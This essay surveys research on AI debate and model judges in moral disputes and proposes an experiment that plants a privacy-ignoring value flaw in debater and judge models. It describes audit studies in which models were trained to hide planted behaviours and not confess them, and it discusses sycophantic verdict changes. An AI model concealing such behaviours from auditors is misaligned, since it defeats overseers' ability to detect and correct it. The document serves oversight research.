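The choice of debaters from the five models made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. Across all question types, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8 to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65%. A developer therefore cannot learn how a model will judge a dispute by asking for its opinion. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always desirable. The care home's charter includes a position on privacy, so a judge that declared a tie between the two bathing schedules would fail to apply it.

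### How often models change their verdicts

In other experiments, the models have no separate judge and try to agree on a verdict themselves. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 posts that had divided readers of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Two models gave their verdicts at the same time, with reasons. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and tried again, for up to four rounds. The models could change their verdicts but were told not to do so just to reach agreement.

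| Pair | Changed its first verdict (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. The two models began with different verdicts and later agreed on about 290 posts, so nearly all of those agreements must have been on GPT-4.1's original verdict. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient, initially clearing the person who wrote the post in 85% of these cases, compared with 51% for Gemini.

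GPT-4.1 was much more likely to adopt another model's verdict when the models answered in turn. When Claude went first, about 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each verdict already given in a round multiplied by 9.2 the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose the same one. For Claude, the figure was 1.03, or almost no effect. The same model could therefore seem firm or compliant depending on when it answered.

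In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had two or three copies of the same model discuss a moral dilemma for six rounds and rate how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. They did this with six models and compared the ratings with those each model gave alone.

Models working in groups rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly to help several, for example by pushing someone to their death to save five others. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times those for a model working alone. This shift was significant for pairs of every model except GPT-4.1, which showed it only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch.

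Two copies of a model can therefore move in the same direction during a discussion, which may strengthen their shared view. Keshmirian and colleagues consider the shift a safety concern, though they accept that some of its possible causes, such as greater impartiality, are easier to defend than others. Groups of people show a similar shift. The researchers also report that groups of Llama 3.3 came to favour some choices with the worst overall outcomes more than before, which is hard to explain as better reasoning about the greater good.

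### Correction or persuasion

Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother her car on the morning of his job interview because he has twice returned it with an empty tank. Gemini says she is in the wrong. GPT-4.1 disagrees, arguing that people may set limits on the use of their property, and Gemini changes its verdict. The transcript would be the same whether Gemini recognised a good reason it had overlooked, or was right that a job matters more than a tank of petrol and gave in to a confident opponent.

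With an answer key, an experimenter can tell whether a changed answer is a mistake or a correction. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models with plausible arguments for wrong answers to MMLU exam questions. The models were more likely to change their answers on subjects such as moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one is a mistake according to the answer key. Without a key, Sachdeva and van Nuenen's 41.2% cannot be divided into mistakes and corrections. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4.1 may have held firm through good judgement or through stubbornness.

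Treating every change of answer as a failure would be just as wrong. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, criticise earlier research on flattery for counting any move away from a model's first answer as giving in. They asked eight models for their positions on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for other positions. On average, models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. This pattern mostly disappeared in a small test with factual questions.

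The value of a model's willingness to accept views close to its own depends on where it starts. If its view of privacy is only slightly wrong, a short argument may correct it. If it gives privacy no weight at all, the correct position may be too far from its own for it to accept. A model with sound values could also end up in error through a series of small concessions.

### What can be measured without a standard

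An experimenter can still test whether a verdict depends on something that should not affect it. Suppose that changing the speaking order reverses the verdict on 20 out of 100 two-option questions. If each question has one right answer, the verdict on each of those 20 must be wrong in one of the two orders, even if nobody knows which. Average accuracy over the two orders therefore cannot exceed 90%. But consistency checks like this can miss a value error that the debaters share, because the error may produce the same verdict every time. For example, two advisers that both recommend shared baths pass the test if they do so in either order.

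Experimenters can look for flattery by changing only the description of the judge, as Carro and colleagues did. They can also change who is said to hold a view while keeping the argument for it the same. Wang and Koch found that models were generally more influenced by a position when it was presented as their own earlier judgement. Better reasons cannot explain the difference, because the content was the same.

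Researchers can also measure pressure towards a particular value. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), attempts to influence models on everyday dilemmas moved their choices towards compassion 32.4% of the time and away from it 3.5% of the time. For loyalty, the figures were 28.9% and 1.8%. A developer could use these figures to see which values are easiest to push a model towards, but not to tell whether the model began with too little compassion or ended with too much.

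Comparing models with people can reveal a shared leaning. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 dilemmas on which human ratings averaged exactly neutral. Three of the four models tested tended to blame the narrator of the dilemma. With no assigned personality, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral and lower scores mean more blame for the narrator. This leaning differs from the average human rating but is not necessarily an error, because the human raters disagreed among themselves.

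The most useful of these measurements for the care home would be a count of the considerations that debaters mention. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had a model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1's explanations cited consent and personal boundaries about 17% more often than Gemini's. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60%. The arguments may have led the models to give these values more weight, or the models may have adopted a verdict first and then copied the reasons that went with it.

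Such a count could show that neither adviser ever mentions privacy, but only if privacy is on the list. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took their 48 values from a larger collection that other researchers had built from conversations between people and Claude models. If those models never raised a consideration, it would be missing from the collection, and the count would not show that a debate had left it out.

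## How a shared value error could be tested

A direct test would need a standard for the right answer, a value error the experimenter knows about beforehand, and control over who holds it. It would also need questions on which that error changes the verdict, with all the relevant facts available to everyone. Each of the earlier experiments lacks at least one of these. The programming debates were not about values, the moral debates had no standard for the right answer, and the experiments with misinformed judges did not vary what the debaters valued.

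Suitable questions are harder to find than they may seem, because privacy alone must decide the verdict. If someone asks the two care-home advisers whether three carers can bathe thirty residents in a morning, ignoring privacy does not change the answer. If shared baths would also break a fire rule, an adviser that ignores privacy may still reject the schedule because of that rule, which reveals nothing about the adviser's values.

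### Four standards

The easiest standard to use is a written specification, such as the care home's charter or an AI developer's document on how its models should behave. An experimenter can remove one clause and work out which verdicts change. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) contains a suitable prompt, which gives a model two versions of a policy and asks for short scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. If the first version is the charter without its privacy clause and the second is the full charter, each scenario should look acceptable only to someone who ignores privacy.

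However, specifications are often unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI models to write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. Three models from different companies then checked whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Any two checkers agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where the five had disagreed strongly. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradict one another or allow several readings.

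The measured rate of violations also depends on which model does the checking. In *BMMS* (2026), the measured rate at which GPT-4o broke the firm rules of its own specification was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5% of 40 test cases, depending on which of three AI models checked them. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so a comparison between two conditions is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The checker should also come from a different developer than the debaters. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 each gave their own answers slightly higher marks under their own company's specification.

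An experimenter can reduce these problems before the debates begin. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five AI judges disagreed less about whether an answer broke a rule when they had guidance on how to interpret the rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends running a draft past models from several vendors and using their disagreements to find passages that need rewriting. The experimenter could also drop every question on which the checkers disagree, but that would leave mostly easy ones.

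A panel can supply knowledge that isn't written down. For example, nurses know what residents find humiliating, and the residents themselves know even better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest what is in effect sandwiching, with the experts' verdicts treated as the correct answers. This works only if the experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually require at least 0.40, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm.

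The psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Average ratings by two of them could differ by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and interviews showed that this was because they took different approaches. One approach put safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and a third gave more attention to cultural background. An average of their scores would represent none of these approaches. Adding raters would not help, because a larger panel would only measure more precisely how common each approach is.

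Panels drawn from the people affected have similar difficulties. In *DisaBench* (2026), raters judged whether AI replies were harmful to disabled people, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.31. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity and erasure. When an extra rater settled the disputed cases, the overall rate of harm rose from 17.5% to 23.6%. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' education and experience of toxic behaviour help explain such disagreements. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a single label may hide whose values define harm. An experimenter who uses a panel should at least say who sat on it and publish the individual ratings.

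People's verdict after long reflection is closer to what proponents of debate want to recover, because Irving and Askell define values as corrected by reflection. If the care-home manager approves shared baths in five minutes but rejects them after a week of visiting, reading and talking, her first verdict was wrong by her own standards. Nobody knows how much reflection is enough. UK AISI's open questions include whether raters do better with more time, even though they produce fewer ratings, and whether they do better after discussing their preferences. Separate groups could reflect on the same question without contact, but if they reached different conclusions, the experimenter would have no single standard to use.

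Reflection also takes a lot of time. If ten people each spent two days on each of 250 questions, they would need 5,000 working days in total. They could not use AI assistants that might share the error, and they might all still have the same blind spot at the end.

The fourth standard comes from moral views that societies later abandoned. A model trained only on old text should hold many such views, and so should its copy, so the experimenter would not have to plant an error. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When given a newspaper heading about Jews in Galicia, one of them continued with a hostile stereotype of the period. *ProgressGym* (2024) provides models for studying moral progress, each built from the text of a different century, with the texts dating from 1221 to 2022. An experimenter could have two copies of one century's model debate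 each other and check whether the verdict moves towards the next century's views.

Old surveys provide ready-made questions. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used 12 moral questions from early opinion polls, such as a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. The researchers used these questions with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930, to study how talking to the model changes the way people today picture the past. The same questions could be used in a debate. The polls provide some outside evidence of what people thought soon after the model's text ends. The researchers caution that the model's answers are not themselves evidence of this, because the written record is partial.

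The main drawback is that these models would be poor debaters. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that their model scored 27.9% on a set of hard science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, and a small modern model scored 51.6%. Modern knowledge can also leak into these models. Talkie correctly identified the American president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to stop before 1931. Much of this risk comes from the later training that teaches a model to converse, because that training usually relies on a modern model's answers. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers from words in the old documents.

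An experimenter cannot avoid these problems by telling a modern model to pretend to be from the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may bring in present-day norms, however carefully someone prompts or tunes them. Comparing old and modern debaters would have its own weakness. Yakura and colleagues point out that no two available models differ only in the date their training text ends; they also differ in style and ability.

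A specification or a panel can test only conformity. If the care home's charter had neglected privacy, the experiment would count a debate that restored concern for privacy as a failure. Reflection comes closer to testing correction, because the people who made the first judgement also reject it. Abandoned views can test correction too, provided that the present view is better and not just more recent. Unlike the other three standards, they give the experimenter an answer key even when the debaters and judge all share an error that nobody planted.

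### Models with planted flaws

The closest precedent for a controlled test comes from auditing, in which an investigator examines a model for hidden faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B (*AuditBench*, 2026). Some were habits, such as flattering the user, while others were closer to values, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or caring about animals so strongly that the model withholds information from users who might harm them.

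The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

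An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest.

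An auditor looks for a flaw knowing there may be one, whereas a debate judge deciding about a bathing schedule has no reason to suspect the advisers. The auditing results therefore show that researchers can plant a value-like flaw and score whether auditors find it, but not that a debate would reveal it. In most of the other precedents, the error is in a text. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors in reasoning for oversight research, and Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI agent hide errors in a body of research papers while another team tries to catch them. In both cases, the reviewer can be free of the error being tested.

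### A proposed experiment

This proposed design combines the planted flaws of the auditing work with a debate. Its standard is a written specification, so it tests conformity to it. The planted flaw is giving no weight to the privacy of third parties, meaning people who are affected by a decision but aren't part of the conversation.

The specification is the care home's charter, which forbids staff to reveal a resident's private circumstances to people who do not need to know them, except to prevent serious harm. In one question, residents have been quarrelling over who may use the stairlift first. A ten-page plan proposes an order of priority and a list in the entrance hall giving each resident's name and reason, including incontinence and panic attacks. According to the plan, visitors read the notices in the hall, and the residents told a nurse their reasons in confidence. The plan would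 end the quarrels, but it is unacceptable under the charter. The debaters and the judge all read the whole plan, and the judge decides whether it is acceptable.

The experimenter uses the charter only as the answer key and doesn't show it to any of the participants. If they saw it, they would be debating what the text requires, and a debater could quote the privacy clause without caring about privacy. Some plans should also be acceptable, such as one in which the list gives only names and times, because otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every plan.

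To plant the flaw, the experimenter trains some copies of a model on conversations in which an assistant ignores third parties' privacy. The sound copies get the same amount of training on the same conversations, rewritten so that the assistant weighs privacy according to the charter. Both kinds of training can be limited to an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The judge is a smaller model that also has a flawed and a sound version.

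Before any debate, each copy judges the plans alone. The flawed copies should accept most of the plans that violate privacy, and the sound copies should reject most of them. Both should give the same answers to factual questions, such as who will read the list. If a flawed copy thinks that only staff enter the hall, the training has introduced a factual error rather than just a value error.

With assigned sides, one debater must defend the plan and the other must oppose it, but nobody tells the opponent what is wrong with it. When only one debater has the flaw, it opposes the plan in half of the debates. With free sides, each debater says whether the plan is acceptable before seeing the other's answer, and neither has to oppose the other. The judge may reject a plan that both debaters support. This gives 12 cells:

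| Debaters with the flaw | Judge | Assigned sides | Free sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sound | Baseline for an appointed opponent | Baseline for debaters who may agree |
| Neither | Flawed | Can one sound debater correct the judge against opposition? | Can two sound debaters correct the judge together? |
| One | Sound | Does it matter which debater must find the objection? | Does the sound debater expose the flawed one? |
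| One | Flawed | Can a sound debater win before a judge who shares its opponent's flaw? | The same, with a sincere opponent |
| Both | Sound | Can a debater find an objection it gives no weight? | Does anyone raise the objection without being told to oppose? |
| Both | Flawed | Can an appointed opponent change anything? | Does the error pass unnoticed? |

The experimenter takes three measurements in each cell. On plans that violate privacy, let r be the share of debates in which somebody raises the privacy objection, a the share of those in which the judge accepts it and rejects the plan, and b the share of the remaining debates in which the judge rejects the plan anyway. Accuracy on these plans is then

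ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose the debaters raise the objection in 90% of debates. The judge accepts it 90% of the time when it is raised, and reaches the right answer 40% of the time when it isn't. Accuracy is then (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.4), or 85%. If the debaters raise the objection in only 70% of debates, accuracy falls to 75%. It also falls to about 75% if they still raise it in 90% of debates but the judge accepts it only 79% of the time. The accuracy score alone cannot distinguish debaters who miss the objection from a judge who dismisses it, and the two problems need different remedies.

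The judge should also decide every plan without a debate, and again after a consultancy with a flawed consultant. A sound judge can see the whole plan and may notice the privacy problem without help, so the plans need to be long enough that the judge often misses it, perhaps with the hall, the visitors and the column of reasons on different pages.

### Training the debaters

The experiment should run all 12 cells twice, first with debaters that only follow instructions and again after training them to win the judge's votes. In the first run, two flawed debaters that are free to choose their sides will probably agree that the list is a good idea, so a low score would be unsurprising. Only the second run tests the claim by defenders of debate that the reward will teach a debater to raise whatever the judge cares about.

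Privacy should decide only a few of the training questions, perhaps one in fifty, so that the debaters have to discover the privacy objection among many others. If it decided every question, they would soon learn to mention it everywhere. After training, the experimenter can check whether they raise the objection on new kinds of plan and whether they also raise it where nobody's privacy is at stake.

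Results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult. They trained a critic on mathematics problems, using the correct answers to calculate its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn how to lead the judge to the correct verdict. In preliminary trials, using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. They add that when two debaters share weights, training for one role may interfere with training for the other. Experimental conditions with one flawed debater need separate weights, which can double the memory required, though separate adapters would use much less.

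Training may also remove the flaw. To check after training, the experimenter should again ask each debater to judge plans alone, with no judge scoring it. If a debater still approves the list but argues against it in debates, the reward has made it useful without removing the flaw. If it now rejects the list, training has changed its values, or at least its answers. Both results would help the manager while the same judge is in charge, but only the second might last if a judge who did not care about privacy took over.

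### How many judgements

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% two-sided significance level. The number of independent judgements needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

About 250 per cell makes 3,000 in all, counting only plans that violate privacy. The acceptable plans come on top.

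These judgements are independent only if each concerns a different plan. If the experimenter runs m debates on each plan and verdicts on the same plan have a correlation of ρ, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five debates per plan and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and each cell needs about 550 judgements. Using the same plans in every cell offsets some of this increase, because the experimenter can compare verdicts on the same plan across cells.

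Some of the most useful comparisons need more judgements. Showing that the flaw lowers accuracy with free sides but not with assigned sides requires comparing two differences. If accuracy falls from 85% to 75% with free sides and stays at 85% with assigned sides, the experimenter needs about 450 judgements in each of the four cells to show this. Twelve cells also allow 66 pairwise comparisons, about three of which would look significant by chance at the 5% level, so the experimenter should name the important ones in advance.

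A success is harder to establish than a failure. With 250 judgements per cell, two cells with the same true accuracy of 85% could easily differ by 6 points in the results, so failing to find a fall would not show that there was none. Ruling out a fall of 5 points or more with the same power and significance level would take about 800 judgements per cell.

### Controls and results

One control replaces the value error with a factual one. The experimenter trains other copies to believe that noticeboards in care homes are electronic and hide medical details from everyone except staff. These copies weigh privacy correctly but see no harm in the list. An appendix to the plan, which all participants can open, describes the hall noticeboard as a sheet of cork. One quotation from it is enough to correct the mistake.

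If debate corrects the noticeboard error but not the privacy error, the failure is related to values. If it corrects neither, these debaters may just be bad at arguing. If it corrects both equally often, experiments on mathematics and programming would be a better guide to questions of value than the argument against them implies.

The second control is an ordinary debate about a story that the judge cannot read, using the same flawed and sound debaters. The two groups should score about equally, because a story's answer key does not depend on views about privacy. Equal scores here and a fall in the main experiment would show that the usual test misses the flaw. If the flawed debaters also did worse on the stories, the training probably damaged their general ability, and a fall in the main experiment would be hard to interpret.

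The result most favourable to debate would be that two flawed debaters, trained against a sound judge and choosing their own sides, raise the privacy objection nearly as often as sound debaters do, and accuracy falls by less than 5 points. That would mean debaters who share a value error can still serve a judge who does not have it. It would be even more impressive if accuracy improved when sound debaters faced a flawed judge, because the judge already had every fact and the debaters would have corrected a value by argument.

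The clearest result against debate would be that, after training, judge accuracy falls by 10 points or more when debaters choose their own sides but doesn't fall when sides are assigned. This would mean that debaters disagree in a way that helps the judge only when someone appoints an opponent. A developer could respond by always appointing one, but more good plans would then be wrongly rejected. If accuracy also fell with assigned sides, appointing an opponent would not be enough.

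When both debaters and the judge have the flaw, accuracy on the plans that violate privacy should be very low. High accuracy would suggest that the flaw was not successfully planted or that the plans contained some other fault.

### Threats to the test

Training on a few thousand conversations would not erase a flawed copy's earlier knowledge that people care about privacy. Sheshadri and colleagues take their models' confessions before further training as a sign that the models were aware of their hidden behaviours. A flawed debater may therefore easily predict that a judge will object to the list. Two models with a natural blind spot might lack such knowledge, so success in this experiment would be an optimistic estimate of how well debate exposes natural errors.

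A stricter version would use a value that appears in no text. The experimenter could invent a rule, for example that residents must never learn the order in which the others woke up, and teach it to the judge but not to the debaters. The debaters would then have to discover the rule from the judge's votes. The rule would be odd and of no interest in itself, but the debaters could not have learned it from their original training data. Comparing their progress with that of debaters who know about privacy but give it no weight would show how much knowledge from the original training helps.

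The planted flaw may also be shallower than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models are narrow adaptations, and they cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that such training changes a small part of a model's internal representations and that investigators can read the change. A value absorbed from millions of documents is probably connected to many of the model's other beliefs and behaviors. Still, the training described here is a harder test than an instruction to mislead, which debate training could override in work by Kenton and colleagues. Planting the flaw through conversations in some models and through documents in others would show whether the result depends on the method. If debate overcomes only one kind of flaw, a developer should not assume that natural errors resemble that kind.

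Listing an alternative can reveal the error. If the judge had to choose between the list with medical reasons and an otherwise identical list without them, the difference would draw attention to privacy before the debate began. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to compare pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. Leading models still missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on the order of the two proposals. The researchers describe their accuracy figures as optimistic because a real reviewer has no matched version to draw attention to the flaw. The proposed experiment therefore shows one plan at a time. A smaller set of questions could add the alternative to measure how much it helps and to indicate how far debates between two listed answers overstate what an opponent can find.

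Whoever counts the objections may also miss them. If an AI model reads the transcripts and also tends to ignore privacy, it may not recognise a vague remark about dignity as a privacy objection. People should read a random sample of transcripts without knowing which debaters had the flaw. They should also read the sound copies' verdicts, because the original model may have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such faults from their models, so an investigator could find a real problem and receive no credit for it.

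### Debaters from different developers

The debates with one flawed debater are an ideal case because the other debater is certain to have the missing value. If accuracy is much higher in these debates than in those with two flawed debaters, developers have a reason to look for an opponent whose values differ from their own model's. Another company's model might not have different values, since models from different developers may share value errors just as they share errors on exams.

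There is some evidence that models from different companies have different values. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. Differences in other values, such as social equity, were less consistent and did not divide the models by company. An adviser that favours efficiency might recommend the list in the hall, while one concerned with residents' feelings might object. Neither tendency is specifically about privacy, however.

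The comparison would add pairs of debaters from two developers, first with no planted flaw and then with the flaw in one or both. The two models should be about equally persuasive on questions that do not involve privacy, because a difference in skill could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in values. A trial could begin with existing models, because Sheshadri and colleagues released versions of both Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B with each of the 14 behaviours. Debaters from different companies could therefore have the same known flaw, such as the exaggerated concern for animals. But the Llama model is five times the size of the Qwen model, so the experimenter would have to handicap it or train the flaw into a more evenly matched model.
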